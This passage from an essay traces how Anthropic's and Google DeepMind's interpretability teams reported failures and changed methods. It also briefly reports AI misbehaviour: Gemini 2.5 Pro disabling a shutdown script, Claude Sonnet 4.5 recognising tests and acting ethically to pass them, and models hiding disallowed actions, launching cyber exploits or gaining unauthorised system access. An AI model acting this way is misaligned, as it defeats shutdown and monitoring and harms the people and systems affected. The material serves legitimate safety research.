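The failure stood for about six and a half months. Olah and Jermyn's warning about misleading statistics still holds, because the features did look bad when the team checked them. But the problem was probably the combination of the tanh penalty with the old training recipe, and anyone who concluded from the February report that tanh itself didn't work would have ruled out a usable method. Informal publishing made it easy to report the failure early and take it back later, without having to establish the cause either time.

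### Gaps in circuit tracing

In April 2025, a month after the circuit tracing papers, Anthropic published a case that the team had studied for one of those papers but left out. Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused a request in which a user disguised a dangerous word. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey had planned to use this refusal as a baseline for a similar request that had partly succeeded.

In the paper's cases, the model refused once it recognised that the user wanted to make something dangerous. The attribution graph for the disguised request had no features for that intention, and suggested that the model was reacting to the object and hardly to what the user wanted to do with it. Chen and Lindsey therefore changed the request into a harmless question about the same object. The model still refused, and wrongly described the question as a request for something dangerous. Tests of the model's answers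 alone confirmed that it was more likely to refuse when the question was disguised than when it was worded plainly.

The graph had led the researchers to a surprising fact about the model, but it didn't explain the refusal. When they traced the features for harmful requests back to their causes, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent activity that the transcoders had failed to reproduce. They suspected that the model had learned in training to refuse disguised words, but found no direct evidence. This is only one case, but the transcoders' failure to reproduce some of the model's activity could limit the explanation for any prompt.

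Chen and Lindsey also disclosed a problem for outside checking. A few features in the published graphs seemed to contradict their account because the example texts shown for them were all about the same dangerous act. These examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow. The team had labeled the features using different data inside Anthropic, where the features looked broader. To show this, Chen and Lindsey listed some varied new texts that activated the features about as strongly. An outsider checking the labels against the public examples would have had good reason to think the labels were wrong, and couldn't have seen the data that justified them.

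In the same issue, Chen and Joshua Batson looked at the most frequently active features, which the team had often assumed were noise. They tried to interpret the top ten of the 30 million features in the transcoder behind *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found plausible readings for six, mostly to do with grammar or the way the model splits text into tokens. One responded to commas and another to line breaks.

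Chen and Batson had expected these features to be meaningless, so they presented being able to interpret six of the ten as good news. But they judged the interpretations themselves and didn't report a blind test like the one from June 2024. The four they couldn't interpret also matter more than four features out of 30 million normally would, because they are active on so much of the text.

### Borrowed methods and smaller disappointments

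The August 2024 issue includes an attempt to reproduce another group's method for getting a model to explain its own features. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the meaning of a word, inserted a feature in place of the word, and let the model finish the sentence. In an 18-layer model, this worked for simple features in the early layers, such as one for "big". With a feature for Michael Jordan, weak insertions produced nothing useful, and a very strong one produced "he is the greatest of all time" without the name. For a feature that responded to "of" in phrases about colour, the researchers found no strength or wording that worked, although their usual automatic method gave it a roughly correct label.

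The method succeeded less often in larger models. Claude 3 Sonnet described a feature for spreadsheets as a thin, flat piece of material. The team kept the technique as a possible supplement to its other methods. After this mixed result in an update, the broader idea returned in December 2025 and May 2026, when Anthropic published work on models trained to describe their own internal activity. Nothing in the feed shows that the early attempt led to the later work.

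The June 2026 note on SAEs that average over a whole turn of conversation reports mixed results. Working with an open-weight model, Anthropic's fellows asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick out a turn from ten candidates by its features. It was right 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which is not surprising because ordinary features often contain particular words from the text. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. Averaging loses detail but gives a better summary.

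A positive result can also include a negative finding. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether suppressing the feature will change an answer. The researchers made ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, with only one in each group that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature, it averaged 0.457, only slightly better than chance. When it also had the connections and another standard clue, it averaged 0.355.

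The improvement is modest, as the researchers said. The first number is arguably more important because it shows how little the usual description of a feature helped. The researchers deliberately chose features that this description couldn't easily tell apart, so the result doesn't mean such descriptions are useless in general. But they also wrote that such groups of features are common in practice, and much of the team's earlier work used the same kind of description to say what a feature was.

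### How much the team had at stake

Most of these failures would have been easy for the team to admit. The tanh penalty was a training detail, and other researchers had invented the self-explaining method. The comparison of SAE designs was more awkward because it showed that rival designs had overtaken the team's own, but Anthropic could adopt them. The most notable exception is the unexplained refusal, which exposed a weakness in the team's newest and most prominent method only 33 days after publication. In August 2025 the team went further and published a whole note that used a toy model to show how transcoders can go wrong.

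That is better than a record of only side projects, but both are narrow, since one concerns a single prompt and the other a toy model. None of the 20 items reports a failure rate across a large set of cases for a method the team had built its reputation on.

The team has also announced large changes of direction without presenting them as failures. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems, and concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. A count of negative results won't include changes like this, because a method can become less central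 without anyone reporting that it didn't work.

### What never reached the site

The refusal case is rare evidence of what the team leaves out. Circuit tracing gave satisfying explanations for only about one prompt in four, so there must be many other graphs that explained little. Chen and Lindsey wrote up the refusal case because it surprised them and led to a discovery. A graph that was merely uninformative would have given them much less to write about. The published failures are therefore probably more interesting than the typical failure, and they can't be used to estimate how often the methods fail.

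The refusal case also shows that researchers can have a doubt before they publish it, since the team had examined the prompt before the paper came out.

The record also can't show what the team would have done without its own site. Google DeepMind's team posted its progress update on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and by October 2026 Anthropic's fellows were posting their full results on LessWrong. Anthropic could have published nearly all of its small failures there and sent its long papers to conferences.

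## Four changes of method traced through the papers

The team seldom presented its largest changes of method as failures, so a count of admitted failures misses them. The long papers are a better guide because in them the team usually explained what a new method was for and what it still couldn't do. Four changes between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough that they can be dated.

### From readable neurons to sparse autoencoders

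In 2022 the team couldn't make sense of many neurons in language models, because each responded to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers can look for the underlying features after training, or they can redesign the network so that the problem doesn't arise. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) chose to redesign the network, because their intuition was that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than untangling it afterwards.

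They changed the **activation function**, the rule a neuron applies to its combined input before passing the result on. Under GeLU, a common rule, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Under the new rule, the softmax linear unit or **SoLU**, the neurons in a layer compete. Softmax is a formula that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total. SoLU multiplies each input by its share:

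SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their outputs are about 2, 0, 2 and 0. An input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the other three passes through almost unchanged, but if the signal is spread evenly, with 1 on each neuron, each output is only 0.25. This favors giving an important feature its own neuron during training.

SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size. In blinded tests, people could then quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activated a given neuron for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

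The paper that introduced SoLU also described its limits. The LayerNorm that follows SoLU enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can be almost invisible just before the LayerNorm, where the researchers were looking, and still reach later layers at full strength. Elhage and colleagues reported theoretical and experimental evidence that this happens. They warned that SoLU might be making some features readable by "hiding" others, but they still considered it a net gain.

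*Toy Models of Superposition* followed 79 days later, with the same two lead authors. In its small networks, features overlapped when they were rare, which suggested that networks benefit from superposition and that it will be hard to design networks that avoid it. The team later added a note to the SoLU paper's discussion of superposition, saying that the newer paper supersedes that discussion. Being able to add such a correction at the relevant passage is a small advantage of owning the site.

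The first SAE paper appeared on 4 October 2023, just over 15 months after SoLU. By then the team had accepted superposition and was trying to undo it after training, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

An SAE reads the activity x at one point in a model and produces a rebuilt version, x̂. In the form that Anthropic gave in April 2024, training minimises this loss, averaged over many examples:

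L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activity, so it penalises inaccuracy. In the other term, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activity, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of that direction. The sum is the total size of all the features' contributions, and penalising it pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features. In a one-layer model, with 131,072 features available, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20 and raised the normalised error from 0.03 to 0.13.

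In the 2023 version every direction had a length of one, so the penalty was λ times the sum of the strengths. Once the team let the lengths vary, the penalty had to include them. Otherwise the SAE could have lowered the penalty by making every feature weaker and every direction longer, without changing what it rebuilt. The researchers considered this change the most important improvement on their 2023 recipe. Neither version of the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the model uses it, so researchers have to check both separately.

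In April 2024, Olah and Jermyn judged SoLU the wrong approach but didn't say why. By then the team had been publishing on SAEs for more than six months. Olah and Jermyn had not given up on redesigning networks, and they announced a working group to explore more interpretable architectures. They also complained that LayerNorm makes circuits harder to analyse. SoLU had needed an extra LayerNorm to keep its performance.

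It is no longer certain that the team was right to move away from analyzing individual neurons. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of the units audited in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main function. The audit was preliminary, and the commentary warns against comparing that figure directly with much lower ones from earlier work. Cammarata also says that the standard evidence for superposition convinced much of the field, including Cammarata, but that the field misread it. If that is right, referees from the same field in 2022 would probably have misread it too.

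### From single layers to attribution graphs

The May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used an SAE to extract many features from a commercial model, but only at one layer. To describe circuits, the team also needed to know how features at one layer produce features at another.

The team had never expected SAEs to be enough on their own, so no single page exposed this limit. In its April 2024 update, a month before the Sonnet study, the team described its main groups as dictionary learning (its name for training SAEs), attention and circuits. It had also recently used SAE features to look for circuits. According to Anthropic's feed, an update ten weeks after the Sonnet study included an item on "five hurdles".

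**Crosscoders** came next, in a preliminary note of 25 October 2024. A concept often persists through many layers of a model. Training a separate SAE on each layer produces separate copies of the feature, with nothing to link them. Researchers train a crosscoder on several layers together, so that one feature can represent the concept in all of them. The team proposed using the same technique to match features across models.

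Five months later, and ten months after the Sonnet study, Ameisen and colleagues combined features that span layers with the transcoder's method of imitating a computation. Each layer of a transformer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position. In a **cross-layer transcoder**, a feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A concept that persists across layers then needs one feature instead of a series of copies, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

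To keep the number of active features low, the researchers used the tanh penalty, which the team had abandoned for SAEs 13 months earlier.

They build an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token as follows.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one. They also record the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide. They hold all of these fixed from then on.
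3. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. At each layer and position they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, which they call the error. On this prompt, the result now matches the original model exactly.
4. They draw a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error and each candidate output.
5. They draw arrows between the nodes. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 therefore contributes 1.5. Because step 2 fixed everything else that could distort the sum, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
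6. They prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. With the usual settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
7. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Then they strengthen or suppress features in the original model, to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

Even pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the diagrams in the papers are summaries that people made from them.

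Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. They gave an 18-layer model the name, an opening bracket and the letter N, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features for producing its word's first letter, and all three meet at features for producing "DAG".

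The error nodes are the weakest part of a graph. An **error node** has arrows leading out but none leading in, so researchers can see that the missing activity pushed the model towards an answer but can't trace where that activity came from. The error nodes also guarantee the exact match in step 3, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, with everything in the error nodes. The team had made much the same point about SAEs in April 2024, in a summary of work by Marks, Rager and colleagues, who had built circuits from features and error nodes in a small open-weight model.

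The idea of putting errors in the graph was therefore public almost a year before the team published its own graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also say that their construction has essentially the same core logic as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, another group. The team's change of method depended partly on outsiders' results, which it could have read wherever it published its own.

The team kept SAEs throughout this change. Ameisen and colleagues present finding features and tracing circuits as two steps of a single approach, and in June 2026 Anthropic still described SAEs as "a valuable tool". Ameisen and colleagues were also careful not to commit themselves to cross-layer transcoders. They wrote that simpler transcoders, or even plain neurons, could replace them and still give useful insights, and that better methods would probably come along. That caution should make a later change less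 embarrassing, but it doesn't recover the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder, which they acknowledged can be significant and justified by the number of graphs it can be used to produce.

### Repairs to the graphs in 2025

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mattered mainly by directing the model's attention. Because they fix the attention patterns in step 2, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For some prompts, that leaves out the interesting part. A model may pick the right name out of a list mainly by attending to the right position, and a graph wouldn't show how it chose that position.

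Here too, the team was the first to describe the limit, in the paper that introduced the method. It published a progress note on attention 32 days later, on 28 April 2025. On 31 July, 18 weeks after the paper, it published a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features, and added the results to attribution graphs.

To make the repair, researchers split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions being scored. They can do this because the model computes the score by matching a query from one position against a key from the other, and both are mixtures of features. Ameisen and colleagues had pointed to this method in March, when they published the graphs, so the team was carrying out a plan it already had. The method goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the team's first long paper,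 from December 2021, which studied which positions attention draws from separately from what information it moves.

A graph also describes only one prompt. To describe the model in general, researchers would need to read the connections between features without reference to any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for the circuits that add small numbers, but they found that the connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs. This was because interference adds connections that don't reflect anything useful the model does. On 29 July the team published a toy model of these interference weights, four days after proposing a new kind of transcoder built from what it called a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

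The broadest doubt is about **faithfulness**, or whether a transcoder works in the same way as the MLPs it imitates. Training rewards it for matching the MLPs' outputs with few active features, but nothing in the loss requires it to compute them in the same way. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table and one who adds repeatedly can give the same answers on a test, and differ only on questions outside the table. A transcoder might therefore match a model's outputs on ordinary text while a graph built from it describes steps the model doesn't take.

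Ameisen and colleagues knew this in March, so they included step 7, in which they changed features in the original model. The effects generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. On 7 August the team published *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which the feed describes as "When transcoders go awry." Researchers know how a toy model works, so they can compare the mechanism the transcoder finds with the real one. However, a toy model can't show how often the problem occurs in Claude, whose mechanisms nobody knows in advance.

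The team did not withdraw attribution graphs in any of these notes, and it kept working on mechanisms. In October 2025, 11 weeks after the faithfulness note, it published a long paper on the geometry behind a counting task. Missing attention was a gap that the team could fill. An unfaithful transcoder is more troubling, because it could undermine explanations already published, and the team addressed that problem in a short note about a toy model. The dates fit two explanations. The team may have judged the risk small, since its experiments on real models had mostly agreed with the graphs, or it may have been slower to pursue the doubt that threatened more of its work.

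### Away from full decomposition

The aim of SAEs, cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs was to break a model into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. Two papers from 2026 have the more limited aim of finding out what a model is representing at a given moment.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation (here, the list of numbers at one point in the model) and describes it in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. The researchers train both together by reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate reconstruction. They use reconstruction to judge the descriptions because, as Anthropic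 explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare them with.

A natural language autoencoder, like an SAE, converts a model's activity into something a person can inspect and then tries to rebuild the activity from it. An SAE produces a short list of features, which someone still has to label. A natural language autoencoder produces text that anyone can read, but it doesn't break the activity into separate parts or trace how one part led to another.

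Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training reward doesn't directly encourage descriptions to be readable or faithful. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information the second copy can use, but a person might understand the same words differently. The researchers therefore tested the descriptions in other ways, and by their measures the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. When they used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had internally identified a situation as a test without saying so, and they supported this finding with independent methods. They released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models.

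Precursors to this change include the site's August 2024 attempt at self-explaining features and its December 2025 cross-post on models trained to answer questions about their activations.

The global-workspace paper, named after a theory in neuroscience, followed in July 2026. Using the Jacobian lens, the team identified a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the set, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the whole set, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

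A full decomposition would also have to account for the automatic processing, most of which the workspace paper treats as background. That is reasonable if the goal is to catch a model reasoning about something it doesn't mention, but it leaves out much of what the team had set out to explain.

Lindsey acknowledged the wider shift on 3 December 2026, 20 months after the circuit tracing papers and almost seven months after the autoencoder paper. The post dates the change to the past year, so most of it had already happened, and gives these reasons for it:

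- **Present-day safety work.** The team increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.
- **Monitoring.** As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey cites a finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
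- **Investigations.** Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Finding the causes and explaining them to the public often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team has recently invested heavily in this work.
- **Generalisation.** Alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape Claude's character, for example, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

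All four reasons are about what safety work now requires. None is about publishing practice or a failure of full decomposition. In Lindsey's account, the team moved because more urgent work had appeared, and basic research on how models think and generalise continues alongside it.

Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 and 2025, teams across the field were getting different results when they mapped the same model into features. It also reports that features that had seemed precise were turning out to be vague. One labelled "God", for example, might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

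The two accounts are compatible, because a team with urgent work to do will be quicker to leave a method that has disappointed it, but might wait for one that is about to succeed. Disappointment is plausibly part of the cause, since the circuit tracing papers report that the team's best tools gave satisfying explanations for only about one prompt in four. But Lindsey doesn't give disappointment as a reason, and the team has kept using features. On 1 June 2026, 25 days after the autoencoder paper, Anthropic published the experiments testing which features affect a model's answers.

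Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind on 1 December 2025, a year before Lindsey's post, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Whether the notes caused the changes

The team published a note or update before each of the three changes of method that began after it introduced short formats. The crosscoder note came before cross-layer transcoders, the April progress note before the attention method, and the attempt at self-explaining features before the autoencoders. Informal publishing may have let the team test a new direction with little effort before committing to it.

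The sequence is weak evidence for that. In 2024 and 2025 the team published 24 updates and notes, an average of one a month, so almost any change of method in those years would have come shortly after one. Working backwards from successful methods also selects the notes that led to them and leaves out the others. The mixture of linear transforms, proposed as a new kind of transcoder in July 2025, doesn't appear in any later title or description in the feed.

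A note may also describe a change already under way. Cross-layer transcoders with millions of features take time to design and train, and the team published its results on them only five months after the crosscoder note, so the two projects probably overlapped. By April 2024 the team had separate groups working on features, attention and circuits, so it didn't need to abandon one line of work before starting another. That arrangement would have made changes of method easier even at a team that sent every paper to a conference.

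SoLU doesn't fit well with the idea that short notes mattered, because the team moved from SoLU to its theory of superposition before the Circuits Updates existed, and it published the main objection to SoLU in the SoLU paper itself. It also described the limitation of attribution graphs in explaining attention in the paper that introduced them. Researchers can write candid sections on limitations in refereed papers too, though they may fear that a referee will use one as grounds for rejection.

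The dates are some evidence that the team could change methods easily. After the warning about hidden features, no long paper in the feed developed SoLU further, and the next one was about superposition. The team evidently didn't spend years defending a design in which it had found a flaw. The evidence is less clear for attribution graphs, because doubts about faithfulness and further work on mechanisms continued at the same time.

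The team changed its methods before openly acknowledging the changes. It published on SAEs for more than six months before saying publicly that SoLU had been the wrong approach, and it was already using natural language autoencoders in audits before it announced that full decomposition was no longer its main focus. Because it had no editor to satisfy, it could have announced either change of mind as soon as it happened. An outside group building on SoLU in 2023 would have had to infer the team's view of it from what the team had stopped publishing.

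## A comparison with Google DeepMind's team, and other explanations for the changes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is the obvious comparison because it worked on SAEs at the same time as Anthropic's team, also inside a large AI company, and also gave up trying to reverse engineer whole models. But it announced this about a year earlier than Anthropic's team did, and on a public forum instead of its own site.

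### Forum posts and refereed papers

Google DeepMind's team posts its informal work on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where the posts are collected in a series called *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. Referees don't review the posts before publication, but other forum members can comment on them. The team's researchers also submit papers to conferences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reported disappointing results for SAEs. Two of its five authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, belong to DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads.

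In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted a related set of results, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, on the forum. They described the post as a list of snippets that they didn't consider "a good fit for turning into a paper". Anthropic's team introduces its Circuits Updates in almost the same terms. So the two teams publish small results in much the same way, and the main difference is that Anthropic's team also usually publishes its long papers without referees.

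### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs were worth the effort that they and others had put into them. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check SAEs against, so they asked whether SAEs could do a useful task better than simpler tools. They chose a task where they expected SAEs to have an edge, detecting that a user wants something harmful even when the request includes a jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's safety training).

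The simpler tool was a **linear probe**. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. A probe can use SAE features instead of the raw numbers, and the researchers limited their SAE probes to between one and 50 features. They reasoned that a probe on the raw numbers might pick up coincidental patterns in the training examples, while one built on a few meaningful concepts should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

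They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, the researchers also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

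The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs lost information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity scored 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

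SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned up differences of this kind before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well, and they acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

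They were also less sure afterwards that the test suited SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and if it isn't, even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. They called their results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They were persuaded by the work of other groups, which had found similar failures when using SAEs to detect concepts, remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs outperform other methods.

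DeepMind's team therefore made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool. Smith and colleagues extended their doubts to transcoders and crosscoders, and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in SAEs.

Anthropic's team had published a similar comparison five months earlier, in its October 2024 note on classifiers, and found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The team used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Smith and colleagues tried this and gained little, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Each team therefore had its own evidence for the course it took, and both had published it informally.

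### The turn away from reverse engineering

By September 2025 Nanda's doubts were broader. Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast by reporting his warning that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "is probably dead". On 1 December Nanda, Engels and colleagues set out the team's new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

They gave both hopeful and disappointed reasons. Models had begun to do things worth explaining, such as noticing when someone was testing them, so researchers could study safety problems directly instead of preparing for them in the abstract. But ambitious work, their own and other people's, had made less progress than they had hoped, and near-complete reverse engineering still looked far out of reach. They listed several obstacles:

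- The approximation error of SAEs and similar tools is significant and shows no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves. When researchers disable one part, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part did.
- Models increasingly work through long conversations, written reasoning and outside tools, which makes the computation much more complicated than a single step from input to output.
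- Networks designed to be interpretable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

Their alternative is to choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress with a **proxy task**, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the goal. They recommend trying simple methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period (the team itself aims for two weeks) they should look for a task that confirms they have found something. A team could adopt this rule for dropping projects quickly regardless of how it publishes.

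In the post, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by trying to improve the trade-off between an SAE's accuracy and its number of active features when they couldn't say what a better score meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from about the same time, Nanda (2025) admitted that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

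One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's work would lead to. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already partly conceded this. They wrote that team members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven science to do, but they agreed that some of the field should keep doing it. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for the post because "most people pivot quietly".

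### How far apart the two teams were

| Date | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Finds a slight advantage for SAE features as classifiers |
| March 2025 | Makes SAE research a lower priority | Publishes attribution graphs, built with transcoders |
| December 2025 | Announces its turn from reverse engineering | |
| May 2026 | | Publishes natural language autoencoders |
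| December 2026 | | Announces its shift in priorities |

The two teams announced their changes in aim at different times and explained them differently. DeepMind's team reported, with numbers, that a prediction had failed, and called part of its past work a mistake. Lindsey attributed Anthropic's shift to what safety work now needs.

The gap in practice was smaller. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with an example from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a **steering vector**, here the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. Subtracting it made the model less aware of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. So at least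 some of Anthropic's team was already doing the kind of work DeepMind's team recommended, a year before Lindsey announced it as the team's priority.

The teams also influenced each other. Nanda, Engels and colleagues thanked Lindsey, Joshua Batson, Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen, all of Anthropic's interpretability team, for feedback on drafts, so they knew DeepMind's case for the change before the public did.

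The comparison shows that a team doesn't need its own site to announce a reversal openly, since DeepMind's team did so on a forum, and that having a site doesn't guarantee an earlier announcement. It can't show whether informal publishing makes change easier, because both teams could post informally whenever they liked. DeepMind's team may also have found it easier to be candid. Although it had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, it took them up after Anthropic's 2023 paper had made them prominent, so it had less reputation tied to them.

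### No clean case of a team that relied on peer review

A better test would be a group that backed SAEs early, published only through refereed venues and later dropped SAEs. No clean example has turned up. Kantamneni and colleagues come closest, since they hoped SAEs would succeed and sent their negative results to a conference. But they also wrote a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". They write that the improvements disappeared when they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare SAEs with.

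Referees often ask for such comparisons, so authors who expect peer review have an extra reason to make them. Review also didn't delay the finding, since Smith and colleagues were citing the preprint in March 2025, months before the conference. Nearly everyone in this small field posts preprints, and many also write for forums. A group that used only formal publication would therefore be unusual in other ways too, and would probably have fewer staff and less computing power than either company's team.

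### Growth, computing power and access to models

Several other things changed at Anthropic while its interpretability team was changing its methods, including the team's size. If everyone it hired in 2023 stayed, at most seven of its 17 members in April 2024 had been there when it published SoLU. Newcomers have no reputation tied to an older method, so hiring may also help explain the changes.

But the team's growth doesn't explain its first change, from SoLU to the theory of superposition in 2022, which came before that hiring. Growth might have slowed the later changes, because people who join a team to train SAEs have a stake in SAEs. It better explains why the team could pursue several methods at once than why one method replaced another.

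Access to computing power can also either encourage or discourage a change of method. According to Anthropic's April 2024 update, the computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and the team tested many combinations of the two to find the best use of a given budget. A company can pay for this work and for a replacement method at the same time, which few university groups can do. But having already spent so much on training a set of features is also a reason to keep using them.

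At DeepMind, access to the company's best models encouraged simpler methods. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems to solve and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Tools that inspect a model's internals needed a lot of computing power on so large a model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they did not need those tools.

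Anthropic's access had a different effect, bringing interpretability into decisions about products. According to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, Lindsey's group audits the company's production models by monitoring their activity for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested. A team doing this work needs methods that give usable answers before a release date. That need probably pushed Anthropic's team away from full decomposition, and would have done so even if the team had sent every paper to a journal.

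### Safety incidents and leadership

Incidents involving Claude created further demand. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Lindsey gives such incidents as one reason for the shift.

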